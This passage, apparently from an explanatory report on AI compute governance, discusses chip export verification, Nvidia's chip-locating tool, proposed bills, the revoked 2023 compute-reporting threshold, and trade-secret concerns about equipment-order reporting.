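C4ADS favors stronger checks on companies that resell chips, with verification after the sale. Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would tighten controls on chip exports.

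President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ calculations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under that threshold, the $3 billion buyer in the earlier example would have had to report its finished data center but not the 8,000 chips it rented while building. Lowering the threshold to 760 H100s, the level in the November rule, would cover both, but officials would also receive reports from many ordinary companies.

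Equipment makers have a serious objection to reporting their orders, because the reports would contain trade secrets. A turbine reservation can reveal where a utility plans to build before it has bought the land, and TSMC's order book contains its customers' plans for future chips. Governments could keep the reports confidential, as American authorities already do with merger filings. But TSMC, ASML, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi are based outside the United States, so several governments would have to share these secrets before any of them could see everything one buyer had ordered.
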